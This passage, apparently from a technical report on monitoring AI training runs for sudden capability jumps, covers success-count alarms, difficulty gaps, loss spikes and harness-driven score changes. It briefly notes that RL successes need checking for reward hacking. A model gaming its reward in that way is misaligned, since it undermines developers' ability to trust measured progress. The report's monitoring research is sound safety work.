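| 405 | 1 in 1,000 | 38 |
| 445 | 1 in 100 | 384 |

An alarm could go off at 12 successes within a window of 50 steps. At the starting rate, chance would produce that many in fewer than one in 1,000 such windows. In this example, the alarm would go off about 120 steps before the jump, which is nearly nine hours at the pace of the DELTA runs. An alarm set at a success rate of 1% would go off about 20 minutes before it.

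The calculation assumes gradual build-up, which the DELTA results don't establish. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. If the early successes are lucky variations on a poor strategy, the count could stay flat until the model happens to find a better one. Their experiment with saved successes offers some support for build-up, because the jump came earlier, which would be unlikely if those successes contained nothing useful. Sun and colleagues don't report how often successes occurred during the plateau, so the alarm remains untested.

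Successes also cluster, because a model may solve one easy puzzle several times, so it would be safer to count the different puzzles solved. Someone also has to check the solutions for reward hacking. That is manageable, since the example run would produce fewer than 50 successes before the alarm.

Partial credit is a less reliable signal than the count of full successes. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose modestly and then levelled off, while full success stayed at zero. An alarm based on partial credit would have been false in that run, at least for as long as training lasted, while one based on full successes would not have gone off.

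Counting successes requires little extra work, and developers don't need to know how the model solves the task. But it works only for tasks that they have included in training and can check automatically. A dangerous skill outside the training tasks would need its own test, and another 768 attempts per step would double the number of attempts the model has to generate. Counting would also miss very rare successes. If the model succeeded once in 10 million attempts, a run of 1,000 steps would probably contain no successes.

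### Gaps in difficulty

The mix of tasks can determine whether a model improves steadily or in jumps. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a one-layer transformer that can already perform each single step of a task but has to learn which step comes next. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. If r is roughly the chance of getting one step right, then for a task with L steps:

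success rate ≈ r^L

learning signal ∝ r^L × (1 − r)

The signal is weak both when the model almost always fails and when it has mastered the task. Short tasks become learnable first, and practising them raises r, which eventually makes longer tasks learnable too. The researchers call this an implicit curriculum because nobody has to arrange the tasks in order.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success, 5 steps | Success, 15 steps | Success, 500 steps |
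|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.5% | Practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | Practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 61% |

With tasks of 5 and 15 steps, the model begins to succeed on the longer ones while it still has much to learn from the shorter ones, so progress is steady. With tasks of 5 and 500 steps, it almost masters the short ones before it gets any signal from the long ones. It then improves very slowly because it has little left to learn from the short tasks, and performance on the long tasks plateaus before it jumps. In the full theory, the gap between short and long tasks is even wider, because choosing the right step gets harder as the list of steps grows.

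Huang and colleagues prove that large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus and that, once success on the harder task reaches 1%, mastery follows quickly. A developer who waits for visible success on the harder task therefore loses most of the possible warning time. The table suggests that falling errors on shorter tasks could be an earlier sign. Between the last two rows, errors on the 5-step tasks fall from 5% to 0.5%, while success on the 500-step tasks rises from under 1% to 61%. The drop in errors is easy to miss on an accuracy chart because the model appears to have already mastered the 5-step tasks.

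This sign would work only if hard tasks are longer versions of easy ones. Huang and colleagues call this assumption a major limitation of their theory, since a hard problem may also require rare skills, planning or search.

The prediction was tested on multiplication, using Qwen models with 1.5 and 4 billion weights and rewarding only exact answers. When trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, the smaller model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When trained on only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The larger model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, each in a separate run.

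The researchers then trained on mixtures:

| Model | Digits, small gaps | Digits, large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 4 billion weights | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps, each length began to improve soon after the one before it, and the models made some progress even on the longest numbers. With large gaps, the next length stayed flat for a long time, and the longest stayed at zero to the end. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits, while the larger model's second mixture has much harder problems as well as bigger gaps.

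A score of zero here comes from one answer to each of 200 problems, so the true success rate could have been as high as 1.5%. The runs also stopped at 1,000 steps, and a jump might have come later. Even so, the results suggest that developers have some control over jumps. They could add tasks of intermediate difficulty so that an ability develops gradually enough to track with ordinary tests.

### Predictable averages

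Other researchers find that reinforcement learning progresses smoothly enough to forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and extended it:

average reward at compute C = starting reward + (ceiling − starting reward) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. For a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 processor-hours and compared it with scores from the next 50,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the measured scores levelled off near 0.65. The method also predicted the scores of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

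This success has limits. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 hours, when rewards rise quickly and less regularly. The forecasts also require a stable training recipe, and the team's initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Both fitted the observed scores well, although the S-shaped curve levels off and the line keeps rising. A good fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence about what happens much later.

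The smooth curves are compatible with jumps because they are averages. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. If one problem goes from never solved to always solved, the average rises by 0.001. The researchers put the margin of error on the ceiling at 0.02, which equals the rise from 20 such problems. Many jumps at different times can also add up to a smooth curve, as Michaud and colleagues showed with parity problems.

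An average can still jump if many tasks depend on the same missing skill. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 bouncing-ball problems from six families, and its average success rate rose abruptly. The smooth maths curves suggest that those 1,000 problems did not depend on a single missing skill after the early phase. Smooth averages can still hide jumps on individual problems, so Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking tasks whose success rate starts at zero.

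### The "aha moment"

The best-known report of a sudden change during reinforcement learning concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through one solution, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that use of the word "wait" increased suddenly after about step 8,000, and interprets this as the start of a new way of reasoning.

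The timing has another possible explanation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length at that step to the change. The longer limit also gave the model more room to reconsider its answers, which may have contributed to the rise in "wait". Without a record of such changes, anyone monitoring a run could mistake the effect of a new setting for a new ability.

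Some of this behaviour was also present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 maths questions and found that some of its answers already contained "aha" and "wait". Reinforcement learning made self-reflection more common, but answers with more of it were not necessarily more accurate.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose starting models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In one, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while "wait" appeared four times in 2.4 million tokens. A monitor that counted the word would have missed nearly all of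 these improvements.

The word "wait" usually came from training data. In Olmo 3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, but about four times per 1,000 after a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to a peak of 17 per 1,000. A rise in "wait" during reinforcement learning can therefore reflect a behavior the model already had.

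### Sharpening or discovery

The dispute about the "aha moment" is part of a larger one over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The answer affects how early a warning can come. If training only sharpens an ability, a developer can find it before the run begins by sampling the starting model many times. For a task that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

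pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@3,000 of 95%. The warning time would then be the length of the whole run, far longer than any precursor in the earlier sections has given.

Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from comparing models before and after training. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which trained models beat their starting models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the starting models matched or overtook them when each had many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reversal for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model's answers had become more reliable but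 less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these problems are poor evidence about ones that seem out of reach.

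The DELTA puzzles are better evidence for discovery, because the starting model failed all 128 attempts at each and the trained model solved nearly all of them. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for a model trained to search for information. The trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16, but the starting model might have caught up with several hundred attempts.

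The result of every such test depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a solved problem as new knowledge only if the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, so some of the knowledge counted as new may not be new.

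The two positions may apply to different tasks. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training sharpens what the model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which training improves the model's performance on subtasks it can sometimes solve, until it can combine them into solutions it could not produce before.

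Suppose a task has five parts, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the parts are independent, it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. If training raises the success rate on each part to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. Before that training, testing a part separately would have taken only about 30 attempts for the same chance of seeing a success, but the developer would have to know which parts to test.

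Sampling also cannot show whether or when an ability will become reliable. A starting model probably has many abilities that succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and most will stay rare unless training rewards them. A developer could use the samples to decide which abilities to track during the run, and repeat the sampling at later checkpoints. In the DELTA run, the partial-credit phase came before the 450-step plateau, so a large sample taken between the two might have found successes that were absent from the starting model's 12,800 attempts.

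## Loss spikes and other noise that can pass for a warning

A monitor that looks for abrupt changes will also flag changes unrelated to a new ability. In pretraining, the most noticeable of these is the loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss that usually disappears within a few steps and can happen hundreds of times in a large run.

### Spikes in Google's PaLM run

In 2022, Google reported repeated loss spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) counts roughly 20, while Molybog, Albert and colleagues report dozens in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). After a spike, the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data from just before and during the spike, and the spike did not come back.

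Harmful content in the skipped batches, such as corrupted text, does not explain the spike on its own. When the team fed the same batches to the model after it had passed the point of the original spike, the loss did not spike. Molybog and colleagues conclude that a spike comes from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the training run.

A team at Meta saw similar spikes in a model with 546 billion weights, and the loss usually recovered within about a dozen steps without skipping any training data. A model with 65 billion weights was moderately unstable, and models with 30 and 7 billion weights had no such instability. In more recent runs, instability doesn't track model size as closely.

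### What recent large runs report

*K2-Horizon* (2026) has the most detailed public record of loss spikes. It describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active on any token. The developers count a spike when the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. By this count, the largest model's pretraining had 376 spikes in 450,000 steps, so an alarm that went off at every abrupt change in the loss would have gone off at least that many times. Of these spikes, 222 occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded by going back to a checkpoint.

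Most of these spikes were short. In the first of the run's two phases, half of the spikes left in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer. One discarded spike raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The 7-billion-weight model needed 3.9 rollbacks per 100,000 steps and the 32-billion-weight model only 1.2, so model size was not the only factor.

Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest model jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed the run from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also passed it without a spike. So a spike can recur in most attempts from a checkpoint without being inevitable.

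*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports training a model with about a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The team attributes this to a change in the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients (the slopes of the loss) into weight changes.

A short spike often leaves no visible damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on two biology models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found almost the same loss on held-out data. Longer spikes sometimes push benchmark results close to random guessing, according to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). A developer who tested one checkpoint during such a spike and the next one after recovery would see what looks like a capability jump.

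### Steps that overshoot

The simplest explanation for a spike is that the steps are too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so with a learning rate η, each step changes w as follows:

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ) × w

With λ = 10 and η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9. The weight jumps to the other side of the minimum at each step but gets closer. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1 and the weight gets 10% further away at each step. After 20 steps, it is 6.7 times as far from the minimum as at the start, and the loss is 45 times as high. The weight diverges when the curvature λ exceeds 2/η.

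When a neural network is trained with plain gradient descent, the curvature often rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there, a state researchers call the edge of stability. In this state, the loss can keep falling on average, with small oscillations. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model with two weights to illustrate how a spike can end by itself. Within two steps, the loss rises tenfold and the weights move into a flatter region, where the same step size is stable. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open question.

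A lower learning rate can prevent loss spikes, but it slows training. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that reducing the rate considerably could prevent spikes in a chemistry model, but the final loss was higher. The learning rate may also explain when spikes occur. In *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the rate declined over the run, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The larger K2-Horizon models kept the rate at its peak throughout pretraining, and their spikes were spread much more evenly.

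### Adam's outdated averages

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g² and divides each step by the square root of v:

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can cause a spike. If a weight's gradient stays tiny for a while, v shrinks, so the same gradient produces larger updates. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default, the updates double in size about every 1,400 training steps. Eventually they are too large for the curvature, the weight overshoots, and its gradient grows. Adam should then make smaller updates, but each new squared gradient counts for only 0.1% of the average. In a one-weight example with β₂ = 0.99, training became unstable at step 782, and the loss recovered only after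 v began to rise at step 845.

The remedy is to lower β₂, so that old gradients drop out of the average sooner. At 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000. Bai and colleagues saw fewer spikes at lower values in a model with 187 million weights. Lowering β₂ isn't a complete cure, because Molybog and colleagues used 0.95 in their 546-billion-weight run and still saw spikes.

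The same delay explains some spikes that developers cause themselves. When they increase the batch size during a run, they usually raise the learning rate too, but v still reflects the gradients of the smaller batches. The steps are then too large until v adjusts to the larger batches, as happened in the *COPUS* experiments.

Bai and colleagues also looked for a warning of the spike itself. They measured the curvature in the direction of the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, and checked when it exceeded 2/η. In a transformer with about 10 million weights, this test matched all seven spikes once they required the curvature to stay above the limit for three steps in a row. But their formula for a given step includes the step after it, so part of the match depends on hindsight. The calculation also becomes demanding for models with many more than 200 million weights.

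The K2-Horizon team tested the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), which developers already log. A one-standard-deviation rise in the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but rises 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The team suspects that the late rise is already part of the spike, which would make the gradient norm another nowcast.

### Logits that grow too large

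An attention head scores how well its query matches each token's key, then turns these scores, called logits, into weights. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 9 get 73% and 27% of the weight. If training makes the logits 100 times larger, the first token gets almost all the weight, and a small relative change in the logits can shift it to the other token. When the Kimi K2 team trained a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits soon exceeded 1,000, a level at which the team says training usually becomes unstable.

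Its remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head's largest logit, S, after every step. If S exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, this halves both sets of weights and brings the logit back to 100. In the full run, the largest logits stayed at the cap for roughly the first 30% of training and then declined without further adjustment.

One run without spikes doesn't prove that QK-Clip prevents them in general. In small tests, *Musec* (2026) found that the same optimizer oscillated or failed to converge at high learning rates. Another remedy is to normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them. Developers can test such fixes with little compute, because *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced logit growth in small models by raising the learning rate, and fixes from large runs worked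 there too.

The logits that the model assigns to possible next tokens can also grow, with a slower effect. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues describe runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit would not change the model's predictions, which depend only on the differences between logits. But software usually stores logits in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring values in this format are about 0.06 apart near 10 but 4 apart near 1,000, so as the logits grow, the model can no longer represent small differences between candidate tokens.

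The rounding error in this last layer grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it is a real precursor of a breakdown, but not of an ability. Calculating the last layer in 32-bit precision kept the runs stable, as did training that layer with a simpler optimizer that doesn't rescale each weight's steps. The researchers also tried the PaLM team's remedy on short spikes in small models, but skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike.

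### Telling a spike from an induction bump

The bump that Olsson and colleagues found in the loss curve also interrupts a smooth decline, but it differs from a spike in several ways:

| | Loss spike | Induction bump |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Loss rises, then usually returns to its earlier course | Loss falls faster than before and stays lower |
| Duration | Often a few steps, sometimes hundreds | About 2,000 steps in the small models |
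| Tokens affected | No particular skill in common | Mostly later tokens that continue an earlier pattern |
| Gradient norm | Rises just before the spike | Probably rises as the parts of the circuit come together |
| Other random seeds | May not occur at all | Occurs at about the same point |

The gradient norm is the least useful of these signals. In the toy model of Singh and colleagues, the gradient also grows when three useful parts begin to reinforce each other, so a rise could accompany either a loss spike or a capability jump.

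The number of tokens affected doesn't help much either, since both events can be concentrated in a small part of the text. Chen and colleagues hid short spikes by leaving out the tokens with the highest loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, although the model then learned less well. The developer has to look at what the affected tokens have in common.

Even a sudden fall in the loss may not reflect learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 brief dips in the loss during each training phase. The developers traced them to duplicate texts, which their sorting method had placed at the same position in each of the 16 parts of the data. Such texts are easy to predict, so the loss falls when they come up and rises again afterwards. The loss on a fixed set of held-out texts would not show the dips, because it doesn't depend on what is in the current batch.

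### Instability that comes with learning

A developer can't dismiss all unstable training as noise, because in small networks instability sometimes accompanies real progress. Notsawo and colleagues found that the loss oscillated more strongly early in training under settings that later led to grokking. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak and colleagues reported that in networks trained with Adam and without explicit regularization such as weight decay, grokking happened almost only at the onset of repeated bursts of instability.

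Overshooting could help by moving the weights from one solution to near another. Bai and colleagues suggest that some spikes mark such a move. They sort the spikes in their transformer experiments into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic types, but say that nobody can yet reliably tell these types apart. For monitoring, it would be safest to test a checkpoint from before the spike and one from well after it. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something more than a temporary disturbance has happened.

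### Differences between seeds

*PolyPythias* shows how much of a training run is due to chance by comparing 50 runs of small Pythia models, ten at each size, with different starting weights and batch compositions. Average scores were similar across runs of the same size. Loss spikes appeared in only two runs, both of models with 410 million weights, and both runs had unusually poor final scores.

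Individual answers varied much more between runs than averages did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs' agreement on multiple-choice answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. Part of the early agreement may come from all the models making the same mistake early in training. A jump on a few questions in one run is therefore weak evidence that the training recipe produces the ability, and an alarm tuned on one seed may be fitted to that seed's quirks.

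The two poor runs also show how hard it is to forecast scores from internal differences. Statistics of their weights, such as the average size and spread, began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped. Using the whole run, the researchers reproduced the final scores of the ten largest models almost perfectly, though a close fit is easy to get with so few runs, two of them extreme. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the scores reliably.

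Repetition across seeds doesn't prove that a change reflects learning, either. The chemistry model's loss spiked under several orderings of its data because its training settings were unstable.

### Gaps between checkpoints and collapses in reinforcement learning

Sparse checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps in case it had to roll back training, but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps for evaluation. In the largest model, 5,000 steps cover about 170 billion tokens.

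A common breakdown in reinforcement learning is entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts at a task become nearly identical. A group of identical attempts gives GRPO no training signal, so progress can stop. The K2-Horizon team encountered this when training its smallest model on maths problems, and avoided it by alternating maths with coding.

An entropy collapse is easy to mistake for the sign of a new skill. Prediction entropy was one of the three best measures in the comparison of 53, but it falls when a model becomes repetitive as well as when it becomes confident for good reason. The success rate on held-out tasks can distinguish these cases, and so can pass@k, because extra attempts hardly help a model that always gives the same answer.

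### Sampling error in checkpoint tests

The most ordinary source of noise is a short test. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 100 questions and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the error in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 7 points.

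Suppose the score rises from 50% to 55% between one checkpoint and the next. Even with no change in ability, a rise of 5 points or more would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. A developer who tests 21 checkpoints makes 20 comparisons between neighbours and should expect about five such rises by chance. Each test would need about 800 questions for a 5-point rise to equal two standard errors.

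Giving both checkpoints the same questions helps, because the developer can look only at the answers that changed. A net gain of five questions is stronger evidence of improvement when fewer answers changed. The model might have solved ten new questions and failed five it had solved before, or solved five new ones and lost none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least ten of 15 changes would be gains 15% of the time, while all five of five would be gains only 3% of the time.

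### Checks for a developer with one run

The strongest check is to repeat the run with several seeds and to train blocked runs, but at the frontier a developer can do this only with much smaller models. The other checks are affordable during a single run:

| Check | What it can reveal | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of changes to data and settings | Jumps that the developer caused | Almost none |
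| Record the largest logits, gradient norm and rounding error | An instability in the optimizer or the arithmetic | Little |
| Measure the loss on fixed held-out texts, by type of token | Unusual batches, and which predictions changed | Little |
| Test again with new questions and at the next checkpoint | Sampling error and temporary disturbances | Moderate, and it uses up warning time |
| Go back and retrain a short stretch with the data reshuffled | Dependence on particular batches | Moderate |

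Researchers can explain some cases immediately by checking the training log. In the Musec experiments, every optimizer produced a spike near step 400, exactly when the schedule raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the attention window. The largest K2-Horizon model's loss rose from an average of 0.88 at the end of its first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, largely because the team had changed the data and restarted the optimizer.

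For a developer with only one run, retraining a short stretch is the closest practical substitute for a second seed. A branch of 1,000 steps would add about 0.2% to a run of 450,000. If the change disappears when the batches come in a different order, it probably depended on them. If it returns, the cause lies in the model's state and could be a developing skill or an instability like the one near step 199,555. The branch should therefore start well before the change. The developer still has to check whether test scores improve and stay higher.

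A branch can't show whether a different seed would have acquired the same ability, because it starts with everything the model had learned by the branch point. This limitation matters less for safety than for research, since the developer has to decide what to do with this particular model.

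## Capabilities unlocked after the run has ended

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, with no retraining in between. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it can see.

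Even a perfect monitor of Astra's training run would have missed this difference, because the weights were the same both times. Better prompts, tools or more computation per answer can also improve a model without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but only in a copy, possibly long after the developer has stopped monitoring.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

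| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The fairer comparison, at a single setting, is 62.7% with 98.6%. The adapter also cost less at that setting, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the likely mechanism for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output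 tokens.

The comparison doesn't show that the adapter supplied a missing skill. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness may remove something Astra relies on. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a related distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user. The comparison also doesn't show how much each feature contributed, because the adapter added both at once.

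It also doesn't measure progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The new model therefore made a large difference by itself, but the reported comparison also included the effect of the harness.

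### Gains expressed as training compute

Percentage points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to reach the improved score without the technique / compute actually used

For example, a model with 6 billion weights generated 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second, fine-tuned copy picked the best one. This beat a model with 175 billion weights that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. The survey covers more than a dozen techniques, including these:

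| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent program that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 | None | 80 times |

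These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported results on benchmarks that favoured the technique. The calculated gain also becomes huge where extra training compute barely helps. For one maths benchmark, their formula gave 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. If an ability stays at zero in every available model, there is no curve from which to calculate a gain.

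In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10, although the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

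For Anthropic's Claude models, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking longer. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, so these numbers are uncertain too. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

A developer can't safely assume that a gain measured on small models will be the same on large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, because some improvements help more at larger scales. A tenfold gain in a small experiment might be twice or half as large at the frontier.

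### What the surrounding software adds

More recent work compares scaffolds, the programs that turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, managing its memory and organising its steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five commercial models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst when attempts affected by a software fault were left out, and 14 points higher when they were counted as wrong.

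Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The results contradicted this, since Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than Anthropic's two smaller models did. GPT-5.5, however, varied by only 6 points. Part of the Opus gap may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold browsed the web differently from the other two. Starace also switched reasoning off for all models.

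In public leaderboard data on 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave, in the strongest cases, the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used, the same switch helped some models and hurt others, so a developer can't measure the effect on one model and add it to the score of the next.

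Testing a model with several scaffolds reveals more of what it can do than testing it with only the best one. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software issues with the best of five scaffolds, but 184 with at least one of the five. Some of the extra 37 may come from having five attempts instead of one, since rerunning the same scaffold would probably also have solved a few new issues.

When an agent improves, it is often hard to tell how much is due to better organisation and how much to extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) slightly changed the prompt of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Results improved beyond the environment that had motivated the change, but the agent also used more tokens, and the researchers could not tell whether the new prompt or the extra tokens mattered more. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that measured success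 rates depend on the computation allowed per attempt. With a limit of 50 million tokens, its attempts cost about $10 on average, so a developer could afford generous limits when testing a few checkpoints.

### Revealed or learned

A better test or probe could in principle have found an ability during the run if it was already in the weights, but not if the model had to learn it afterwards. For example, probes read grammatical knowledge from Pythia before its outputs showed it. The distinction between existing and newly learned abilities resembles the one between sharpening and discovery in reinforcement learning.

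One clue to whether a model already had a capability when the run ended is how much it could have learned from the later intervention. The instruction to think step by step contains no information about chemistry, so a model that answers a chemistry question correctly only with this instruction must already have had the knowledge. If the model instead needed fine-tuning on 10,000 worked chemistry problems, it may have learned something new from them.

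Scaffolds can produce a third kind of gain, which belongs to the whole system. A model that calls itself hundreds of times to search for a solution may solve problems that it could not solve in a single short answer. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce a scaffolded model's results without the scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded model, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

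The researchers also prove that some scaffolds can carry out searches that a model restricted to short reasoning cannot, whatever its weights. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem of a certain kind, such as determining whether a route connects two points in a network. A probe of the weights might detect the ability to take each step of a search, but not the result of taking hundreds of steps in the right order.

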